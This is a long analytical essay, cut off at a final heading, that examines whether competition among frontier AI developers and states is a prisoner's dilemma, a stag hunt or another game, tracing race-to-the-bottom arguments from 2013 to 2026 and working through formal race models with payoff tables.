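# The case that frontier AI development is a prisoner's dilemma

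## What the prisoner's dilemma argument claims

A few companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, build the most capable AI models or ones close to them. Many people inside and outside these frontier developers describe their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing, whatever its rivals do, but all of them would do better if all held back than if all raced. Racing means developing or releasing models as fast as possible, with some reduction in safety work. Restraint means slowing, pausing or withholding development or release to lower risk. If the description is right, the companies will not maintain mutual restraint on their own, and someone outside the industry has to enforce it.

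The term "prisoner's dilemma" comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. There it means something much narrower than "a contest that leaves everyone worse off", and the case for outside enforcement depends on that narrower meaning.

### The two prisoners

In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, persuaded two colleagues to play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they wanted to know whether real players would learn to reach the outcome that the new theory picked out. In May of that year Albert Tucker, a Princeton mathematician, presented the game as a story to an audience at Stanford. Tucker is often credited with the name too, but his handout was titled "A Two-Person Dilemma".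 *Does the Prisoner's Dilemma Refute the Coase Theorem?* (Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García, 2014) traces the first published account under the name "prisoner's dilemma" to a 1957 textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

In Tucker's version, the police hold two men separately on a joint charge. If only one confesses, he receives a reward of one unit and the other pays a fine of two. If both confess, each pays a fine of one. If neither confesses, both go free.

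The two men are the players, confessing and staying silent are their choices, and the rewards and fines are their payoffs. Each man gets 1 by confessing and 0 by staying silent if his partner stays silent. If his partner confesses, he loses 1 by confessing and 2 by staying silent. Confessing is therefore each man's dominant strategy, meaning that it is better for him whatever the other does. So both confess and both pay a fine, when they would both have gone free if they had stayed silent.

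Mutual confession is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only his own. Mutual silence is not one, because either man could gain a unit by confessing.

Game theorists label the four payoffs with letters. T (temptation) goes to a player who defects alone, R (reward) to each when both cooperate, P (punishment) to each when both defect, and S (sucker) to a player who cooperates alone. A prisoner's dilemma is any game of this form in which T > R > P > S.

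### The argument for AI developers

With companies in place of prisoners, racing in place of confessing and restraint in place of silence, the argument needs four premises.

1. Racing alone beats mutual restraint (T > R). A developer that races while its rivals hold back wins market share, attracts investors and gains influence over how the technology develops.
2. Racing beats being the only one to hold back (P > S). If the rivals race anyway, a developer that stops only makes it more likely that one of them will dominate.
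3. Mutual restraint beats mutual racing (R > P). Hurried development raises the shared risk, which is the chance of a catastrophe that harms every developer, whoever causes it.
4. No binding agreement is available, and the prospect of future dealings does not discipline present choices.

So every developer races, and they all end up with P even though they all prefer R. To reach R, they need external enforcement, meaning penalties or controls imposed by a body other than the competing developers.

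The first premise depends on a first-mover advantage, the extra payoff from reaching a capability before rivals do. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), lists influence over standards, access to new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage. Standards and markets matter directly to companies, but the other two matter mainly to governments, and the report's formal model has two countries as its players. The list therefore only partly supports the premise as applied to companies.

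One fear behind the second premise is that whoever first controls artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans across cognitive work, might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take control over everyone else. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes this fear in order to dispute it, and mostly discusses states. A company can have the same fear, but less extreme ones, such as losing its customers and its best researchers, support the premise just as well. A company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals has one more reason to fear S, because dropping out would leave the frontier to them.

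The third premise concerns how the developers themselves rank the outcomes. The game leaves out the interests of everyone else who would suffer in a catastrophe, just as the prisoners' payoffs leave out the interests of the public. So the premise is false if the companies would rather all race than all stop, even if racing is terrible for the world.

Premise 4 concerns the rules of play rather than the payoffs. Tucker's police keep the prisoners apart, but letting them talk would not be enough to prevent confessions. A prisoner who has promised silence still does better by confessing, and he knows that his partner is in the same position. There is no penalty for breaking a promise, and the two will not play again. Flood and Dresher's two colleagues played repeatedly and did not simply defect every round. Nash pointed out that this did not make defection irrational in a single play, and he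 described how a threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation in a game with no fixed end.

### Checking the payoffs

The table below shows illustrative payoffs for the first three premises. They come from putting sample values into the payoff formula that Abraham and colleagues built for two countries. In each cell, the first number is developer A's payoff and the second is developer B's.

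| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 70, 70 | 53, 77 |
| A races | 77, 53 | 65, 65 |

So T is 77, R is 70, P is 65 and S is 53. If B holds back, A gets 70 by holding back and 77 by racing. If B races, A gets 53 by holding back and 65 by racing. A does better by racing in either case, and because the table is symmetric, so does B. Both therefore race and get 65 each. This is a Nash equilibrium, because a developer that stopped racing alone would drop to 53. It is the only one, because in every other cell a developer that is holding back could gain by racing. It would go from 70 to 77 if the other were also holding back, and from 53 to 65 if the other were racing.

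In a single play, only the order of the four payoffs matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use 4, 3, 2 and 0 for the same game. A rich company with a large lead and a small one trying to catch up may assign different payoffs to the outcomes and still be in a prisoner's dilemma, as long as each ranks its own four outcomes in this order. Neither has to know how the other ranks them, because a dominant strategy is best whatever the other player does.

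The argument still holds if T > R fails only for A, who would rather match B's restraint than exploit it. If A knows that racing is dominant for B, A expects B to race, and A's best choice is then to race too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "common knowledge" prisoner's dilemma, because it works only if A knows B's ranking and trusts B to act on it. The problem might go away if both developers had A's preference.

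The sizes of the payoffs start to matter once someone proposes a remedy. If a regulator fines any developer that races, a fine of 5, in the table's units, changes no one's choice, since racing alone still yields 72 against 70 for mutual restraint. A fine of 10 cuts the payoff from racing alone to 67, so neither developer has a reason to abandon mutual restraint. But mutual racing is then worth 55 each, which still beats the 53 for holding back alone, so a race already under way would continue. Only a fine above 12 makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. "External enforcement" thus covers measures of quite different strength, and under a weak one the developers may still need a way to stop together.

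### Three games that are easy to mistake for it

Each of the first three premises establishes one inequality. If only one of them fails, the result is another well-known game.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Premise that fails | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | none | both race |
| Stag hunt | R > T and P > S, with R > P | 1 (T > R) | both hold back, or both race |
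| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 2 (P > S) | one races, the other holds back |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | 3 (R > P) | both race |

The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. In this game, each player does best by matching the other, whether the other holds back or races. If T in the table were 68 instead of 77, the developers would be in a stag hunt, and each would hold back if it were sure the other would too. Inspections that showed each developer what the other was doing might provide that assurance without any penalties. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that knew its rival was holding back would still do better by racing.

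Even in a stag hunt, a developer may struggle to get assurance that its rival will hold back. If it doesn't know what the rival will do and so treats both possibilities as equally likely, it expects 66.5 from racing in the altered table (the average of 68 and 65) and 61.5 from restraint (the average of 70 and 53), so it races. If both developers reason this way, both race, as they would in a prisoner's dilemma.

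In chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If AI development is a game of chicken, mutual racing is the worst outcome for both developers, so one that is certain its rival will not yield prefers to yield itself. Lowering P from 65 to 50 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into chicken. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave room for this possibility by declining to say whether an actor should race even when it is certain that its opponent will, partly because human extinction may be much worse than the opponent's dominance. Someone who believes extinction is that much worse has given up premise 2. The danger in chicken is bluffing, since each side gains by convincing the other that it will never stop.

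If R falls to 60, the game becomes deadlock, in which racing is still dominant but both developers prefer the race to mutual restraint. An observer cannot tell the two games apart from conduct alone, because the developers race in both. The case for regulation still differs, because an enforcer in a prisoner's dilemma helps the developers reach an outcome they want, whereas in deadlock it overrides them for the sake of other people.

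There are more than two frontier developers, so racing is dominant if it leaves a developer better off than restraint however many rivals hold back. In a many-player stag hunt, racing is better when few hold back and restraint is better when most do, while in chicken the reverse is true. A larger number of developers can also make the dilemma worse. In the simplest model of a public good, each player gives up the whole of its contribution but receives only a share of the resulting benefit, and that share shrinks as the group grows. The philosopher Philip Pettit also described the "foul dealer", a lone defector who leaves the cooperators worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Premise 2 describes this situation, which is why one holdout among five or six developers could be enough to unravel an agreement.

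### Competition, lower safety and a dilemma

Discussions of an AI race often conflate three claims. The first is that developers compete for the same customers, researchers and investors, which hardly anyone disputes. The second is that competition lowers safety by leading companies to test less or release sooner than they would without rivals. This does not follow from the first, since buyers might reward the more reliable product. The third is that the competition is a prisoner's dilemma, and only this claim implies that racing is a dominant strategy. It does not follow from the other two, because developers in a stag hunt also compete and may cut corners, but each would stop racing if the others did.

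Some of the usual evidence for the dilemma supports only the weaker claims. Abraham and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which each actor's decision to accelerate presses the others to do the same. This plausibly explains how competition erodes caution, but in a strict prisoner's dilemma a developer would race even if every rival held back. A company that speeds up only when its rivals do is behaving more like a player in a stag hunt. Pressure could still matter in a prisoner's dilemma by increasing the gain from racing, which in the table is 12 against a rival that races and only 7 against one that holds back. Distinguishing the two games requires evidence of what a developer does when its rivals hold back, which is much rarer than evidence of everyone racing at once.

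Market data on how long a frontier lead lasts are relevant to premise 1 because a lead is worth less if rivals soon erase it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would bring a state lasting dominance, because states that are behind can copy, steal or sabotage. They lower T, the payoff for racing while the rival holds back, until it equals R, the payoff for mutual restraint. Racing then never does worse than restraint, but it no longer does better against a rival that holds back, so mutual restraint can be an equilibrium.

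Premise 1 also depends on marginal risk, the shared risk that one developer's racing adds, given what the others do. Shared risk makes R better than P, but it also lowers T, because a developer that races alone suffers from it too. In the table, 8 more units of harm to the lone racer would lower T to 69, below R, and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. The total danger therefore has to be large enough that the developers want a mutual halt, while the danger any one of them adds has to be small enough that it would still rather race when the others hold back.

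OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is relevant to the first two premises because Google and Anthropic had held back comparable systems before it and had to decide again afterwards whether to release them. Developers' behavior under competition since then is evidence on premise 2 and, where they have made promises to each other or to the public, on premise 4. The theory of repeated games is also relevant to premise 4. Experiments with race games can show how people or language models behave once an experimenter has set the payoffs, but not which payoffs a real company faces. The best available evidence on premise 3 is what developers say they would do if everyone else agreed to stop, though it deserves less weight because they give up little by saying it.

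## How AI development came to be described as a race to the bottom, 2013–2026

Writers on AI risk were warning of a "race to the bottom" on safety by 2013. The early warnings mostly claimed that competition pushes developers to take fewer precautions, which is a weaker claim than that racing is a dominant strategy. The players have changed from unnamed future teams to companies, then to the United States and China, and in 2026 back to companies. A conclusion about one set of players may not hold for another. For instance, a government can fine two companies that break an agreement, but no one can fine two superpowers for doing so.

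### Unnamed teams and multipolar traps, 2013–2014

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, presented an early model that later writers still cite. In it, several teams, which could be companies, governments or university groups, compete to build the first true AI, assumed to be extremely powerful. Each team decides how many precautions to take, and precautions slow it down. The winner's AI then either works or causes a disaster, depending on how careful the winner was. The teams differ only in skill, and the only relationship between them is their "enmity", meaning how much each would mind losing to another.

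In this model, each team reduces its precautions a little in response to the others, until no team gains by reducing them further. Armstrong and colleagues call this a race to the bottom and its end point a Nash equilibrium. They never mention the prisoner's dilemma, and the label would not fit the model in general. In the version where no team knows anyone's capability, all the teams take full precautions without any agreement if skill matters enough or enmity is low enough. The danger of the race therefore depends partly on how the teams feel about each other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest several remedies, including building trust and encouraging teams to merge.

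Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the same worry to a much larger readership. In the book, "projects", which may belong to companies or governments, compete for a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. A race dynamic exists whenever one project fears that another will overtake it. A project in such a race might well accept more risk than it would if it were alone. But it might still stop if it knew that its rivals had stopped, and then it would not be in a prisoner's dilemma.

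The blogger Scott Alexander gave the idea its most popular image in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He used Moloch, an ancient god who appears in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, to represent what he called multipolar traps. In such a trap, each competitor can get ahead by sacrificing something it values, but once all have done so, none is ahead. The prisoner's dilemma is one of his examples, along with arms races, fish farming and capitalism. He expected technological change to weaken what keeps these traps in check, such as spare resources and coordination, and saw a superintelligence with worthless goals as one possible result.

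Some multipolar traps work by selection instead of choice. Competitors that refuse the sacrifice go out of business, leaving only those that accepted it. This could happen among AI developers even if most would rather match a rival's restraint than exploit it, because the cautious ones might lose their investors and researchers to less cautious ones. A prisoner's dilemma depends on what each player prefers, so evidence that cautious companies fail does not show that AI developers are in one. Later writers have used "Moloch" just as broadly. Mogi, in *AI, Moloch, and the race to the bottom*, blames it for addictive social media and nuclear arsenals as well as the race toward dangerous AI.

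### Companies take up the argument, 2017–2018

By 2017 AI companies were discussing the problem themselves. *Avoiding the Precipice* (2017), by GoodAI, a company working on general AI, described "extreme competition" that was already affecting where researchers went to work. That description does not imply a prisoner's dilemma or any other particular game.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with too little time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

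This is a promise to hold back alone, which is the worst outcome for a player in a prisoner's dilemma. It makes sense only if OpenAI would not much mind losing to a careful rival, and the company claimed as much by adding that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build beneficial AGI. OpenAI's stated preferences toward such a rival therefore violate premise 2 (P > S). The promise did not extend to rivals that OpenAI considered careless, and the charter names no outside body to decide which rivals are careful or how close they are. OpenAI also wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have a real effect on how AGI turned out. A company that believes this has a reason to keep pace with the frontier until the promise takes effect.

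OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from early 2023, described the clause as a commitment to assist others "instead of racing with them". In April 2026, the company's chief executive set out newer commitments in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), and a German news report, heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission*, described a shift of focus from the charter's concern with safety toward the economic benefits of AI. The charter, including the clause, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

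In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, also from 2018, Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of describing AI development as one. Companies and governments that think they are in a race may cut corners and neglect cooperation even if their supposed rivals are not racing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh discussed industry research groups as well as states, and urged researchers to find other ways to frame AI development.

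Their warning matters most in a stag hunt. If each developer keeps hearing that its rival will never stop, each has good reason to race, and both will. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, both would race anyway, so the talk could at most make them race harder.

### Why AI companies might underinvest in safety

The most careful statement of the company version came a year later in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who then worked at OpenAI. They asked why competition does not cause a race to the bottom on safety in every industry. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they do not abandon safety tests to get there. The most plausible explanation, the paper argues, is that companies in established industries pay for much of the harm they cause. Customers who know a product is dangerous pay less for it or buy something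 else, injured people sue, and regulators impose penalties. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years has a selfish reason to be careful. Markets, liability law and regulation therefore raise the "bottom" to which competition can push safety.

These incentives are weaker when buyers cannot judge a product or when it harms someone else. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the buyers. Bystanders have no say in the purchase, so the price does not reflect the risk to them. Liability law and safety regulation partly make up for this.

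Askell and colleagues expected all of these incentives to be weaker for AI. Buyers cannot check the safety of a neural network whose decisions even specialists struggle to explain. Waiting to see what goes wrong after release does not help them if the first serious failure is irreversible. Companies also measure the risks poorly, so an overconfident one may unintentionally spend too little on safety. Regulators with the same poor information may be too strict or too lax.

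Much of the harm would also fall on third parties. When a court buys biased software for assessing defendants before trial, the defendants suffer rather than the court. Diffuse harms, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, are hard to pin on a single company. In a catastrophe, the damage might exceed what the company and its insurer could pay, and beyond that point a worse disaster costs the company nothing more. Few regulations targeted AI in 2019, and Askell and colleagues thought AI would be hard to regulate well because regulators would need detailed technical knowledge and companies could move abroad. They added that if progress came suddenly, a company might gain an enormous advantage before customers or courts could react.

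All this explains why a company might spend less on safety than the public would want. It does not show that the companies are in a dilemma with one another, because they might be content with the result. Askell and colleagues argue that the companies share a problem only if safety falls below the level the companies themselves would prefer. In 2019 they believed that many companies did want to be closer to what is best for society. That belief concerns premise 3 (R > P), and the paper does not test it.

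Suppose several companies are building similar systems, and coming first is worth more than coming second. If one company cuts its safety work to go faster, it becomes more likely to finish ahead of the others, which gives them a reason to make the same cut. Once they all have, they are in roughly the same order as before but are building riskier systems. In the extreme case, even the winner barely benefits from having its system.

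The argument assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage, which Askell and colleagues concede may not exist. Latecomers can use the leader's research and enter the market knowing more about it and its rules. They therefore present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. They also assume that companies care only about profit, although they find this implausible and warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

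### A wider problem than the prisoner's dilemma

Askell and colleagues call the situation a "collective action problem" and mention the prisoner's dilemma only in footnotes. They seem to have chosen the broader term on purpose. The social theorist Jon Elster defined a collective action problem as one in which each individual benefits from not cooperating "regardless of what others do", which makes defection a dominant strategy. Askell and colleagues replaced those words with "given what we expect others will do", so their definition also covers two stag hunters who distrust each other. In another footnote, they observe that a stag hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma.

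The paper is not entirely consistent on this point. It states in one passage that a race to the bottom has a single equilibrium, which is true of the prisoner's dilemma but not of the stag hunt. It also leaves open whether an AI race would produce a collective action problem at all.

They then ask what would make companies more likely to cooperate. Cooperation here means keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, so two companies can cooperate and still compete to build the better model. This asks less of them than a slowdown or a pause. If p is the probability that a company assigns to its rival's cooperating, the company should cooperate when

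pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P.

Each of their five factors changes one term of this inequality.

| Factor | Meaning | Change |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The company is more confident that its rival will cooperate | p rises |
| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation is worth more | R rises |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | S rises |
| Low advantage | Exploiting a cooperative rival is worth less | T falls |
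| Shared downside | Mutual defection is worse | P falls |

Building trust can be enough to produce cooperation in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma the payoffs have to change first. With the sample payoffs used earlier (T = 77, R = 70, P = 65, S = 53), defection is dominant, so no value of p satisfies the inequality. If T drops to 68, the game becomes a stag hunt, and the company should cooperate once it is more than about 86 percent sure that its rival will. Raising S from 53 to 60 as well lowers the required confidence to about 71 percent.

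Askell and colleagues recommend correcting false beliefs about rivals and risks, doing joint safety research, opening development to outside scrutiny, and rewarding or penalising companies according to their safety standards. Companies could do some of this themselves, and other industries have tried to regulate themselves. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the American nuclear industry inspects its own plants, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, a similar programme for chemical companies. This may be partly because a government body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose real sanctions.

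### From laboratories to superpowers, 2023–2024

In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories described AI laboratories as locked in an "out-of-control race" and asked all of them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to pause.

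A verifiable joint pause might be enough if AI development is a stag hunt, but only a moratorium would hold if it is a prisoner's dilemma.

Later in 2023 Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which lists the "AI race" as one of four main sources of danger. They argued that competition between companies for markets, and between states for military power, could drive them to deploy unsafe systems or hand control over to AI. This claim about competitive pressure soon reached textbooks. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list race dynamics among the "risk amplifiers" that make every other AI risk worse, and they give collective action problems a separate entry.

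In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that focused on competition between states. He urged the United States to compete hard to stay ahead of China, partly for safety reasons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) recounts his view that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it by taking extra time over alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue their designers' intended goals. He thought the country could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. He also feared that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could make a totalitarian government permanent.

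Aschenbrenner's case differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which racing makes everyone less safe. He expected a race won by a wide margin to make the winner safer. The economics of research races gives this some support, since Askell and colleagues note that a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed the further ahead it is. But two rivals cannot both have a wide lead, and if each tries to get one, the likely result is the close race he wanted to avoid. Rendall and colleagues add that he assumed China would not start a preventive war and that the United States would spend its lead on safety, and they doubt the Trump administration would do so. A company that considers itself the most careful developer can make the same argument about its own lead, and the same doubts apply.

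Describing the race as one between states rather than companies also affects what governments are willing to do. The US government could enforce an agreement between two American companies caught in a prisoner's dilemma, but it has a reason not to if it believes it is racing other states. Rendall and colleagues point out that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of falling behind. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also described a race between states when he called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

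Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing toward superintelligence, but warn that it may start if it believes the United States is. They quote a recent chapter in which Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. If they are right, talk of a race now does another kind of harm besides the one Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about in 2018, because it supplies an argument against the enforcement that a dilemma between companies would require.

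### Arguments over which game it is, 2024–2026

Writers used the word "race" for different kinds of competition. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing exercises about the future of AI, distinguishes races between companies, between companies with state backing, and between states. It links the first kind especially to governments that leave companies free to develop AI as they like and ignore the risks. On this view, such a race results partly from a government's decision not to intervene.

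From 2025 several authors wrote down payoffs for states and reached different conclusions. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that each state would rather hold back if the other did. They call this a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. In the same year Abraham and colleagues at RAND published a model of two countries in a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rejected the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race to AGI, partly on the grounds that a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race. That effect fits a stag hunt better than a strict prisoner's dilemma. By 2026 the dispute had extended to a ban, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

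Some of the most vivid arguments for the prisoner's dilemma also fit other games. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might likewise accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. Such officials would prefer mutual racing to holding back alone (P > S). That preference rules out chicken, but it holds in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

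These results are about states, and applying them to companies requires further argument. An AI catastrophe would harm a company's owners and staff as surely as anyone else, which supports modelling the situation as a stag hunt. But a company that holds back may lose its customers and investors within months, and it cannot respond to a rival's lead by threatening war.

By the second half of 2026, the prisoner's dilemma was common in public arguments about AI, and people applied it to Anthropic and OpenAI as readily as to the United States and China. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies joined the debate about speed by signing a statement titled *Pacing the frontier*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a paper from the same month, cites both, along with economists'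 models of patent races and the journal version of the 2013 Oxford model.

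## Formal models that derive the dilemma

Formal models of the race derive the payoffs T, R, P and S from more basic quantities, such as the value of winning, the speed gained by cutting precautions and the danger this adds. Anyone who doubts the dilemma can then see which quantity to dispute. None of the models below uses data about real companies, so they can show what the dilemma depends on, but not whether frontier developers are in one.

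### When precautions cost speed

In their 2013 model, Armstrong and colleagues give each team a capability, which measures how fast it could build AI if it took no precautions. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. A team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 1 scores −0.1, so it loses to a team with a capability of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.5, which scores 0.

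After a team wins, the outcome depends only on that team's safety level, s. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies the model to firms and explains that an enmity of 0.4 means that a firm considers a rival's victory 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

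Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability. The leader wants to be as careful as it can be without losing. If it leads the second team by Δ in capability and chooses a safety level of s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. The second team's expected payoff would be about s − Δ if it overtook the leader and (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is at least e.

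With an enmity of 0.4, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.25, which means a 75 percent chance of disaster. The chance falls to 50 percent with a lead of 0.2 and to zero with a lead of 0.4. If enmity is 1, meaning that losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, a leader that is 0.1 ahead accepts a 90 percent chance of disaster.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous because the second most capable team is likely to be closer to the first. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and an upper limit μ. When μ is high, skill matters a lot and a team gains relatively little by cutting precautions. With n teams, the average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1). If μ is 1, that gap is a third with two teams and a sixth with five.

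The next table shows the overall chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with μ set to 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even their own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every column, the risk of disaster is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities. Such a team can slightly improve its chance of winning by cutting precautions, but doing so raises the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, cutting precautions isn't worth it on average, so both teams take full precautions. Once they can see each other's capabilities, the leader sometimes finds a rival close behind and cuts its precautions to stay ahead.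 When its lead is wide, it can't offset that added risk by being more careful, because it was already taking full precautions.

Partial knowledge can be worse than full knowledge, as the columns for an enmity of 0.5 show. A team that knows only that it is weak takes few precautions, even when its rivals are weaker still. This also creates an exception to the rule that adding teams increases the danger. If μ is high and each team knows only its own capability, more teams can reduce the danger, because a weak and careless team is then less likely to win.

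Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 in effect didn't know even their own capabilities, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies that publish test scores with each new model are closer to the bottom row.

In this model, a team's best safety level depends on its rival's, so no level is dominant and the race to the bottom isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose neither of two teams knows its own or its rival's capability, and e and μ both equal 1. Against a rival that takes full precautions, a team does best with a safety level of about 0.82. Against a rival that takes none, it does best with about 0.33. It still takes some precautions in that case because the rival's victory would be a certain disaster, so the team is better off trying to win with an AI that has some chance of working. Neither team wants to change its level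 only when both choose 0.5, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.25. Each would get 0.5 if both took full precautions, so mutual restraint is still better for both (premise 3).

This difference affects what an outside enforcer can achieve. In a prisoner's dilemma, forcing one developer to hold back leaves the other racing as before, but in this model, forcing one team to take full precautions leads the other to voluntarily raise its safety level from 0.5 to about 0.82.

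### The two-country model

Abraham and colleagues allow only two choices. Each country either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by moving resources away from reducing risk. Both choose at the same time, and exactly one of them is certain to build AGI first. The payoffs depend on four quantities:

- A is the value of getting AGI first.
- B is the value of coming second and adopting AGI once the other country has built it.
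- x is the chance that a country that holds back still finishes first against one that races. It is less than one half. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance.
- c is the expected cost of the extra danger, which both countries bear in full if either of them races.

The earlier payoff table used A = 100, B = 40, x = 0.3 and c = 5. The next table shows how to calculate each payoff and what happens if c rises to 20.

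| Outcome for one country | Formula | c = 5 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, races alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 77 | 62 |
| R, both hold back | 0.5A + 0.5B | 70 | 70 |
| P, both race | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 65 | 50 |
| S, holds back alone | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 53 | 38 |

A country that races while the other holds back raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. Winning is worth A − B more than losing, so racing gains it (0.5 − x)(A − B) and costs it c. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when

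(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

In the example, the left side is 0.2 × 60 = 12. The first set of payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma because its cost of 5 is less than 12, and the second is a stag hunt because its cost is 20.

The other two inequalities hold automatically. R − P equals c, which Abraham and colleagues take to be positive, so both countries must prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. P − S equals (0.5 − x)(A − B), so a country whose rival races always does better by racing too. The cost c drops out of this comparison because the rival has already imposed it. The model thus assumes premises 2 and 3 and leaves only premise 1 open, so it cannot produce chicken or deadlock. In their appendix, Abraham and colleagues consider a negative c, which would make mutual acceleration the best outcome for both, but dismiss it as implausible. Their result is therefore not evidence that developers would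 prefer a mutual halt.

Premise 1 is sensitive to x. Racing here means taking resources away from safety work, and if a developer spends little on safety, cutting that spending may not add much speed. Suppose racing alone raises the chance of winning only to 55 percent, so that x is 0.45. The gain from racing then falls from 12 to 3, and even a cost of 5 turns the dilemma into a stag hunt. Premise 1 is also sensitive to the gap between A and B, which for companies depends partly on how long a market lead lasts.

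A higher c doesn't guarantee restraint. In the stag hunt version of the example, a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance of its rival holding back is greater than 12/c. That threshold is 60 percent when c is 20 and about 92 percent when c is 13, barely above the boundary. This explains why Abraham and colleagues recommend ways for rivals to verify each other's conduct even where the risk is large enough to end the dilemma.

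They also assume that both countries estimate the risk the same way. If one thinks c is 5 and the other thinks it is 20, the first will race. If the second knows this, it will race too, because racing is always the better reply to racing in this model. The less worried country therefore determines the outcome for both. In the model, a single racer creates all of c, so the game could also change if a second racer added to the risk.

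### When only the careless developer is at risk

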